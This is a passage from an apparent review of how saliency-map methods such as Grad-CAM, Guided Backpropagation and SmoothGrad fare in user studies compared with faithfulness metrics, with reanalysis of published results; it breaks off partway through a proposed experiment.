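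Someone who saw the first network's maps and understood the problem should have disagreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." In a study that ranks methods by average trust, that answer would lower Grad-CAM's score, even though the maps had revealed a real fault. A method that always highlighted the white coat, whatever the network used, would have scored higher.

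The opposite mistake is also possible. A person can rate a map highly because the network's answer is obviously correct, because the map is tidy, or because the map reveals a sensible reason for the answer. Only the third requires the map to contain any information about the network. Asking separately about the map and the network would help, but participants would still be giving opinions about a process they can't see.

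Among these studies, only the comparison of VGG-16 with AlexNet scored trust against a known difference in reliability. It is therefore the closest to a test of calibrated trust, although it covered only one pair of networks. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) complain more broadly that user studies often ask subjective questions about usefulness without measuring anything objectively. Their own study, which included SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, tested whether explanations improved people's decisions in model development.

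None of these studies asked participants to rate smoothed GBP. Averaging seems to make GBP maps look more coherent, judging by Nielsen and colleagues' ratings and Smilkov and colleagues' examples, so it might well raise trust ratings too. It would be less likely to help with the task in which Selvaraju's workers did no better than guessing, because GBP maps lack information about the class and averaging does not add it.

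## Studies that test users and score the same maps

Several studies have given people a task with a right answer, such as predicting what a classifier will do, either in addition to asking for ratings or instead of it. Most also compared the results with metrics. None of the studies tested smoothed Guided Backpropagation (GBP) on users. The nearest evidence comes from GBP without averaging and from averaged versions of the plain gradient.

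### Trust and performance in one experiment

Kares and colleagues measured rated trust, user performance and seven metrics for the same three methods: GBP, Grad-CAM and LIME. Instead of using gradients, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters the image, records how the output changes and highlights the sections that affect it most.

Kares and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one method, and the results cover 166 people. The participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps.

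The researchers picked 12 ImageNet classes at random, and every participant worked through all of them. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network, ResNet50, labels correctly. Then they marked which of six more photographs they expected it to label correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction by answering several questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

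The table gives the Grad-CAM group's averages and how far the other groups differed from them, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Grad-CAM | GBP compared with Grad-CAM | LIME compared with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.33) | +0.06 (−0.26 to 0.38) |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.34) | +0.05 (−0.29 to 0.38) |
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | −0.07 (−0.30 to 0.17) | −0.11 (−0.33 to 0.11) |
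| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.08 | +2.20 (0.16 to 4.24) | +3.23 (1.33 to 5.13) |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | +2 points (−1 to 5) | +3 points (1 to 6) |

Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that GBP would do best on both user reactions and abilities, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. The results did not support this prediction. Trust hardly differed between the groups, and the Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy best.

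Trust ratings were similar for the three methods, but trust in the classifier could still be nearly 0.4 of a point lower with GBP than with Grad-CAM, or a third of a point higher. The study does rule out a gap as large as the one point that Bhusal and colleagues found between normal and adversarially trained networks.

The study was also smaller than its design required. Kares and colleagues calculated in advance that 174 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *f* = 0.175, where *f* is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread within groups. In a comparison of three groups, the chance depends on

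$$\lambda = N f^2 = 174 \times 0.175^2 \approx 5.3$$

At the usual 5% threshold, this gives about a 52% chance of detecting a difference of the size they were looking for. Reaching 80% would take about 318 people.

Grad-CAM's lead over GBP in estimating accuracy is not very secure either. Its p-value is 0.03, and the researchers made six comparisons of performance (three pairs of methods on two measures). A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.0083. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME would still be significant after this correction.

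The way the maps were displayed may also have helped Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps lay on top of the photograph, while LIME maps showed the photograph only faintly and GBP maps didn't show it at all. Kares and colleagues put the original directly above every map to reduce this problem, but people in the GBP group still had to match the two pictures in their heads.

No group worked without maps, so the study can't show that any method helped. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates of 37% to 40% for single photographs as only slightly better than chance. Participants might have made fewer errors by marking every photograph as correctly labeled. ResNet50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, this would have given an error rate of about 25%.

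### How GBP came out ahead on the metrics

Kares and colleagues scored the maps that participants had seen, 36 for each method. They computed Insertion and Deletion as described earlier, starting Insertion from a blurred image and replacing deleted pixels with black. Monotonicity is the correlation between the scores in the map and the class probability as pixels are restored. Entropy is low when a few pixels hold most of the total score. Average sensitivity is the typical change in a map when the image changes slightly.

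| | Better if | Grad-CAM | GBP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower, according to the paper | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Localization | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

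On this reading, GBP scores best on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. But the direction given for Sparseness is probably wrong. Entropy and Sparseness are both supposed to measure how concentrated a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues treated higher Sparseness as better in their tests of NoiseGrad, and Hedström is the lead author of Quantus, the software that Kares and colleagues used to compute the score. If higher is better, GBP scores best on five metrics and Grad-CAM only on Insertion.

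Only Insertion, Deletion and Monotonicity are meant to measure faithfulness. GBP came first on two of them and last on the third. Kares and colleagues suggest that GBP may suit regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, but they call the evidence inconclusive. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the randomization tests, in which GBP maps did not depend on the layer that determines the class. GBP's good Deletion score may also be partly due to the damage that scattered black pixels do to a photograph.

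### Which metrics went with better estimates

To find out whether a metric could stand in for a user study, Kares and colleagues checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They fitted a separate model for each metric and method. In the table, each number is the change in people's error, in percentage points, for a rise of 1 in the metric. The words mark the statistically significant results. "Right way" means that better scores went with smaller errors, using the directions in the paper:

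| | Grad-CAM | GBP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54, wrong way |
| Deletion | 2.36 | 43.43, right way | 24.32, right way |
| Monotonicity | −5.53 | 32.37, wrong way | −0.86 |
| Sparseness | 13.97 | −46.33, wrong way | −13.33, wrong way |
| Entropy | −15.26, wrong way | 9.03, right way | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | −305.60, wrong way | −1.63 | −95.04, wrong way |
| Localization | −13.80, right way | −17.78, right way | −5.38 |

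When the share of a GBP map's highlighting inside the object's bounding box was 0.1 higher, people's error was about 1.8 points lower. The paper reports an entropy result that ran opposite to the expected direction, but its results text lists it under the GBP group, while its table and discussion list it under the Grad-CAM group.

Five significant results are in the expected direction and seven are in the opposite direction. Kares and colleagues conclude that most of the metrics are inversely related to human understanding, and that only Deletion and localization behave as expected. Reversing the direction of Sparseness would change the count to seven expected and five opposite. The results for average sensitivity would still be opposite to expectation, because people did better where Grad-CAM and LIME maps were less stable.

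However, none of these associations is reliable, because each metric has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical models account for some participants being better at the task, but not for some classes being harder. Suppose the network is right 40% of the time on one class, but most participants guess about 75%, an error of about 35 points. If GBP's maps for that class happen to have high Monotonicity, the statistical model treats the same mistake by some 55 people as 55 separate pieces of evidence against the metric.

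With 12 independent classes, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. With 660 independent answers, roughly the number in each group, 0.08 would be enough. The paper's tests are much closer to the second case. The paper also ran 21 tests, which would produce about one false alarm even if they were valid. A better test would use many more classes and give each class its own random effect in the model.

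### Learning to predict a classifier

In a much larger experiment, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn how a network behaves from its maps and apply what they learned to new pictures. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per group.

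There were three tasks, each with its own network:

- In the first, the network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background.
- In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape.
- In the third, it had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused.

Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw a saliency map with each study picture and others saw none. Nobody saw maps for the test pictures, since a map can give away the answer without explaining it. In the wolf and fox tasks, the network was wrong on half the pictures, so naming the animal correctly would not have helped.

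The score for a method after *K* study pictures is the accuracy of people who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of people who saw none:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying } K \text{ pictures with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying them without maps})}$$

The final Utility score combines the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. On the wolf task, SmoothGrad's score of 1.20 corresponds to an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 62% without maps.

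| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The control map highlights whatever stands out in a picture and ignores the classifier. It is a useful control because any map might make people pay closer attention to the task. Colin and colleagues write that the control map made people worse at predicting the network, and that a wrong explanation is therefore worse than none. The results on two of the tasks support this, but on the leaves the control map scored slightly above 1.

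They call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested, though Grad-CAM has the higher average score, both across all three tasks (1.11 against 1.09) and across the wolf and leaf tasks alone (1.22 against 1.17). No method helped on the third task, which used foxes. The claim about SmoothGrad rests on significance tests. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly beat having no map on the wolf task, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on the leaf task. SmoothGrad is the only method that did so on both, but Grad-CAM scored 1.10 on the leaf task, only 0.03 below SmoothGrad. It is safer to call SmoothGrad the most consistent method across these two tasks.

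The comparison between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient provides some of the best evidence on how noise averaging affects users. People who studied SmoothGrad maps of the wolf network correctly predicted 74% of its answers, compared with 66% for those who studied gradient maps. For the leaf network, both groups correctly predicted about 85% of the answers.

Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features. The wolf network relied on large areas of background, which a gradient map breaks up into speckle. The leaf network relied on veins and edges, which are already thin, so averaging had little to repair. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test SmoothGrad directly against the gradient.

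### When even the right map doesn't help much

If people do badly with a map, either the map lacks the information they need or they can't read it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) separated these two causes by including an artificial "oracle" map, which highlighted the image according to simple rules designed to reveal the answer.

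They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one. The other 42 did two tasks. In one, they chose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains, one of which had been trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks by mistake. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. One group saw no maps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either only while studying examples or during the test as well:

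| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the no-map group is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five to seven people in each group, the study could have detected only very large effects. Its published intervals for the first task match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but each person gave 15 answers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

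SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result in choosing a network. The 19-point drop when people had its maps during the test just missed the corrected significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.010. Participants' comments may explain the difference. People who saw maps only with the examples tended to look for similar pictures or general patterns, while those who had them throughout mostly tried to interpret each map. Still, two groups of five or six people could differ this much largely because of who was in them.

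With the oracle maps, people choosing between networks were right only 75.6% of the time, even though the highlighting always indicated the right answer. They had to work out the rule for themselves, and their accounts of it varied widely. Poor user performance is therefore weak evidence that a map is unfaithful, because people can fail even when the map contains everything they need.

Im and colleagues write that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but this holds only for the oracle maps on one task. About 42% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one network misclassified cars as buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. On the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed that the network never changed a negative answer, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The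 maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern.

A map can also help people without describing the network. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw one of three heatmaps, three similar training pictures from the predicted class, or nothing more. One heatmap came from Grad-CAM and another from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. The third came from a salient-object detector, which outlines the main object without using the classifier.

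| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three heatmaps did not differ significantly on ImageNet, so the map that ignored the network was about as useful as the two based on it. On the dog images, Extremal Perturbation and the training pictures made people significantly less accurate. The test was deliberately difficult, with two thirds of the labels wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on the dog images.

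Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for ordinary ImageNet photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. They compared people with the network working alone, which accepted or rejected labels based on its own confidence. After reweighting, people shown any of the heatmaps beat the network by about 6 to 8 points, and confidence scores without a map accounted for 4 of those points. On the dog images, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the network alone.

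The researchers had also tried the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, but dropped both after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They did not test whether averaging would have made the maps usable.

### Can a metric stand in for people?

Colin and colleagues plotted each method's Utility against its Deletion score to look for a link between usefulness and faithfulness. They describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, and note that the least useful methods on the wolf and leaf tasks scored among the best on Deletion. Insertion and a third faithfulness metric predicted usefulness no better. The paper plots these results but gives no correlation coefficients.

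Each task compared only six methods, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. Pooling the tasks doesn't solve this, because each used a different network and different pictures. The results are good evidence that one can't pick the most useful method by its Deletion score, but they don't establish that faithfulness and usefulness are unrelated, or that making a map more faithful makes it less useful.

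Colin and colleagues found a closer link with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people can see where to look but not which feature of the ears determines the answer. On the foxes, the highlighted regions were very similar for every method. But they were even more similar for Integrated Gradients on the leaves, where the maps did help, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

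Nguyen and colleagues compared metrics with people's accuracy picture by picture, using 150 pictures from each collection that the network had labelled correctly. Their three metrics measured localization, not faithfulness. The correlations with accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. The highest correlation explains only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

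These correlations may be low partly because the human scores are noisy. The design guaranteed only two people for each combination of picture and map, and the accuracy of two people on one picture can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Such coarse scores would weaken the correlation even if localization mattered. Every label in this comparison was also correct, so the correlations don't show whether better-placed highlights help people catch mistakes.

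Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, took photographs of angry and happy faces and hid everything except the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. Theirs is the only one of these comparisons besides Kares's to include GBP. They showed 5% of the pixels at first and increased this to 60% in ten steps. At each step, 62 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the emotion or answered that they didn't know, and the network classified the same masked faces.

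People were most accurate with GBP, less accurate with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and least accurate with the gradient. The gap was widest with about 15% of the pixels visible, and by 45% people could recognize the emotion with any method. No method was clearly best for the network's own accuracy, which was highest with the gradient at some visibility levels.

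Biessmann and Refiano conclude that metrics that don't involve people don't represent what matters for human interpretability. Their experiment is a fair test of which pixels help people recognize a face, but it did not ask anyone to predict or explain the network. Nie and colleagues showed that GBP partly recovers the edges of the original photograph, so it should help people recognize faces even if it explains the network badly. An edge detector might have done as well, but the study did not include one. Participants saw each face with all three methods, so many would have known the answer by the second series. The random order kept this from favouring any one method, but the repetition probably made the differences look smaller.

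The mismatch between metrics and people also appears with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings and found that the relationships depended heavily on the dataset. The diversity metric, for instance, correlated negatively with satisfaction on one dataset and positively on another. The study measured perceived quality, so it doesn't show whether the metrics would predict performance any better.

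Yeh and colleagues provide the main evidence that a faithfulness metric can agree with the results of user tests. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network to rely on the photograph and another to rely on the caption. They checked this by showing each network only half of the picture. The caption network was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate, no better than guessing, with the photograph alone.

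Sixteen people saw maps from both networks and said which half each network used. With four kinds of map, each person gave eight answers, which makes 32 answers per method:

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Map optimized for low infidelity | 0.00 | 28 of 32 (88%) |

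The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the first three differ by a single answer each, and their results are all consistent with guessing. Averaging cut the gradient's infidelity by almost a third, and people gave one more correct answer. If the true rates of correct answers were 47% and 50%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 4,000 answers per method.

The optimized map's lead is too large to be luck, but the metric and the user task measured almost the same thing. Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity for this test by removing either the left or the right half of the picture, and they optimized the map for exactly those two changes. Its infidelity is zero because its scores in each half add up to the change in output when that half is removed. Participants then had to say which half mattered. For a classifier of ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance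 which two regions to compare.

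## Why a trusted map can be unfaithful, and how to test for it

People may trust a map that describes the model badly, or distrust one that describes it well, for at least four reasons. They may prefer maps that trace the object, averaging may remove speckle that matters, a tidy map may make the network seem reliable, and a faithful map may be too complicated to use. All four could be true, but each is still partly conjecture.

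### People reward maps that trace the object

Viewers can check a map against the photograph but not against the network's computation. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found that viewers can therefore judge an accurate map harshly. They gave blurred photographs to a network trained on clear ones. As the blur increased, its Grad-CAM maps drifted off the object, and in one picture the map for "fish" marked a man instead. Zhang and colleagues accept that such maps reflect the network's reasoning but regard them as misleading to users.

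Their remedy is to train a new network on blurred pictures with two goals, the right label and a map that resembles the original network's map of the clear picture:

$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega_M\,L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M})$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the clear-picture map, $\hat{M}$ is the new network's map, and $\omega_M$ is the weight on the match between them. The paper calls the correlation between the two maps "faithfulness", but it does not measure whether the new network depends on the highlighted pixels.

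In their larger study, 155 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw blurred pictures with a label and a map, and gave their own view of what each picture showed:

| | New network's map | Original network's map |
|---|---|---|
| Weak blur: rated truthfulness, out of 10 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Weak blur: rated helpfulness, −3 to 3 | 1.56 | 0.15 |
| Weak blur: people's labelling errors | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Strong blur: rated truthfulness, out of 10 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
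| Strong blur: rated helpfulness, −3 to 3 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Strong blur: people's labelling errors | About 20% | About 20% |

Under strong blur, people rated the new maps as more truthful and more helpful but did not label the pictures more accurately. Under weak blur, the new maps halved their errors, though the raw difference is only about 1.9 standard errors. The trials seem to have used only correct labels. A map that points to the named object helps when the label is correct, but it might just as easily persuade people to accept a wrong one.

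In a smaller study, 32 people explained their ratings. They liked maps that marked the right object and its parts, left out everything else, covered neither too much nor too little, and had the right shape. These criteria require no knowledge of the network. However, Zhang and colleagues had asked how well each map represented the label, which invites people to compare the map with the labelled object. People may not judge maps the same way when asked about trust in the network.

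The explanation is plausible for smoothed GBP but untested. GBP partly recovers the photograph and averaging reduces the noise, so the smoothed maps should show shapes clearly.

### Averaging may remove real dependence

Averaging could raise trust while lowering faithfulness if the network responds to the speckle that viewers dislike. Researchers still disagree about whether it does. Ye and Farnia measured a drift away from the raw gradient, but this is a loss of faithfulness only if the raw gradient is the right reference.

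The gradient map itself may not be faithful to the network. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Shah and colleagues, who found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks do not indicate the features those networks rely on, although adversarially trained networks did not have this problem. If the finding holds generally, a smoothed map could differ a good deal from the gradient map without losing any accurate information about the network.

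This explanation probably matters less for GBP than for the plain gradient, because GBP maps lack the negative signals even before averaging.

### A tidy map may pass for a sound model

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive people about why a model behaves as it does. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, people responding to the trust statement have to judge the model directly from the map.

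It is unclear how much a map's tidiness affects that judgement. Bhusal and colleagues changed both the network and the map. When Kares and colleagues kept the network fixed, trust in it hardly differed between GBP, Grad-CAM and LIME, although their maps look very different. A direct test would be to show people tidier and less tidy versions of one method's maps for the same network.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether a network with plausible maps is sounder. It used explanation-guided learning, which trains a network to give the right answer while steering it towards evidence that people consider relevant.

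They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and asked networks to name the garment. Each training set also contained one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a type of background that tended to go with the garment
- a tint over the whole picture

The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. The researchers tested each network at a 10% match, which is chance with ten classes, to see how well it did once the shortcut had stopped working. They trained ResNet18 and a vision transformer on training sets of 20,000 pictures each.

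Two of the training objectives acted on the gradient map. With $\xi$ for the absolute map scaled to add up to 1, and $E$ for a mask that is 1 on the garment and 0 elsewhere, they added one of these penalties to the usual classification error:

$$L_{\mathrm{inv}} = \|\xi \odot (1 - E)\|_1, \qquad L_{\mathrm{align}} = 1 - \cos(\xi, E)$$

The invariance penalty is the share of the map that falls outside the garment. The alignment penalty is lowest when the map has the same shape as the mask. A different objective, sufficiency, gave the network extra training on pictures showing only the garment and put no penalty on the map.

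| | Penalties on the map | Extra training on the garment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the garment | Up to 14 points higher on average | More modest gains |
| Accuracy when the shortcut stops working | At most 1.6 points higher on average | Up to 4.8 points higher on average |
| Reliance on the garment over the shortcut | Small, inconsistent gains | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background shortcuts |
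| Faithfulness on ResNet18 | Better in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps | Often worse |

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance by showing the networks either the garment alone or the shortcut alone and comparing the accuracies. Training towards plausible maps changed what the networks relied on in some settings, but much less dependably than it changed the maps. The accuracy gains may be overstated because, according to the main text, each penalty's strength was chosen by accuracy on the same test pictures, though an appendix mentions validation pictures instead.

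The maps improved most for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the picture. If the networks had fully switched to using the garment, the maps from those last three methods should have shifted to it too. This suggests that part of the improvement was in the gradient rather than in the networks' behaviour.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels in order of importance and then in the opposite order. After each of $n$ steps, they checked whether the network kept its original answer:

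$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$L_i$ is 1 if the answer is unchanged after step $i$ when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. $M_i$ is defined the same way, but with the most important pixels removed first. The cubed factor gives early steps most of the weight. With 20 steps, the tenth has a sixth of the weight of the first.

In one case with the coloured square, training ResNet18 with a combination of four objectives made it more accurate without the shortcut and more reliant on the garment. Its maps also became more plausible, but this faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the map's focus had shifted towards the garment more than the network's reliance had. The map of the network trained without this combination could score well because it marked the square, which that network used.

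The experiment used artificial pictures and did not involve users or GBP. Its result also differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, whose training on maps improved accuracy considerably. One possible reason is that their network learned to match another network's map of a clear picture. Unlike an outline of the garment, such a map contains information about how the other network solved the task.

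### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

A plausible map is dangerous in practice because it can hide a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues studied this using networks with a known fault. In one task, networks estimated age group from an X-ray of a hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training picture of one age group, so a network could recognize the group by the tag. They called a network defective if adding the tag to other pictures switched its answer to that group more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every class and cue they tested.

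They then compared maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The "ideal map" here highlights only the tag:

| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, tag present: similarity to the ideal map (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag present: similarity to the same map (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| No tag: similarity between the two networks' maps (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

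GBP marked the tag best when the network used it, but it also gave the most false alarms. This is expected of a method that partly copies the photograph, since a tag has sharp edges. The gap between the first two rows is still wider for GBP (0.20) than for SmoothGrad (0.13) or the gradient (0.09), and the same is true for the knee X-rays and dog photographs. GBP maps therefore contained information about the fault, but someone with only one network's map would see a highlighted tag whether or not the network used it.

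When the picture had no tag, the GBP maps of the defective and normal networks looked much alike, so a user would have little warning of the defect. The lower scores for the other methods are only mildly encouraging, because two normal networks can also produce different maps, and the table doesn't compare normal networks with each other.

Averaging barely changed how well the gradient map matched the ideal one. The score went from 0.65 to 0.66 on hands, 0.51 to 0.49 on knees and 0.71 to 0.76 on dogs. Averaging therefore did not remove this dependence, though a tag is far larger than a speck. All the methods did badly when the cue was a blurred background, and GBP's similarity to the ideal map fell to 0.13 on the hand X-rays.

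Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of the participants about possible false cues. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method in this part of the study. Another group saw scores for how strongly named concepts affected the answer, and another saw the training pictures that had influenced it most. The table gives the median answers:

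| | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, defective network | Warned, normal network | Warned, defective network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective unless people knew about the cue, and that even then only the concept scores led people to reject the defective network. That conclusion is fair if the standard is rejection, since a median of 3 means undecided. But people with SmoothGrad maps rated the defective network one point lower than the normal one whether or not they had been warned about the cue, while people without explanations never rated it lower. Judged by this difference, SmoothGrad improved calibration a little, though medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure.

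*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. To test for a visible cue that someone already suspects, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps of pictures that contain the cue, for the class that the cue goes with.

### A faithful map may be too complex to use

Colin and colleagues argue that people need explanations that compromise between completeness and simplicity. A list of all a network's weights, for example, would describe it perfectly but help nobody. To test the idea, they compressed each saliency map as a JPEG file, assuming that simpler maps compress better.

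Simpler maps were associated with better predictions of the network on one task, apparently the one with huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. JPEG also compresses speckle poorly, so this JPEG-based measure of complexity cannot distinguish a map that is complex because the network is complex from one that is noisy.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids that confusion by constructing the explanations artificially. In a user study, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about time series using explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some differences in correctness did not lead to differences in understanding, so a better faithfulness score does not guarantee that users will understand a model better. However, this does not show that faithfulness doesn't matter.

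### The case for plausible maps

The strongest argument for plausibility is that people have to understand a map before they can use it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a requirement for intelligibility, which is in turn a requirement for usefulness. On this view, a faithful map that looks like noise fails at its purpose, and improving a metric is a weak goal if it doesn't help any user.

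*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also criticises faithfulness metrics. Many explanation methods alter the input and record the response, and many metrics do the same, so a metric may favour methods that share its assumptions. The paper proposes scoring an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output. This score was developed for tables of data, not images, and it can reward a feature that predicts the output even though the model doesn't use it. If every X-ray with a tag shows a young hand, the tag predicts the output of a network that looks only at bones.

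Their criticism does not make plausibility a valid measure of faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that plausibility metrics compare a map with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to equate plausibility with faithfulness.

Experiments could test the claims of both sides. Defenders of plausibility would have to show that more plausible maps of the same network help people predict its answers or catch its mistakes, including when the network relies on something unexpected. It is not enough to show that people like the maps or can name the object from them.

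Those who put faithfulness first would have to show that maps with better faithfulness scores lead to better decisions, or name a purpose that needs no human reader, such as an automated audit. If they also claim that plausible maps do harm, they need evidence that such maps make people accept more wrong answers than they would without a map.

### Calibrated trust in numbers

An invented example shows why average trust is a poor way to choose between maps. Suppose people rate their trust in a network's answers from 1 to 5 after seeing one of two kinds of map:

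| Invented ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Map B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

People trust the network more with map A than with map B, however accurate the network is. If the network is right 90% of the time, the average trust rating is 4.18 with A and 3.48 with B. But the ratings with A hardly depend on whether the network's answer is right, while those with B differ much more between right and wrong answers.

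Suppose also that the ratings in each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen correct answer then gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56% of the time with A and 80% with B, compared with 50% by chance.

Even the result for B needs a comparison with people who saw no map, because they can often recognize a wrong label from the photograph alone. If their ratings were 3.8 and 2.6, the difference would also be 1.2, and map B would have added nothing to it.

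### A proposed comparison for smoothed GBP

The following experiment is a proposal. It would measure faithfulness, trust and user performance on the same pictures, and randomly assign each participant to one of seven groups:

| What the group sees | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No map | Measures what people can do unaided |
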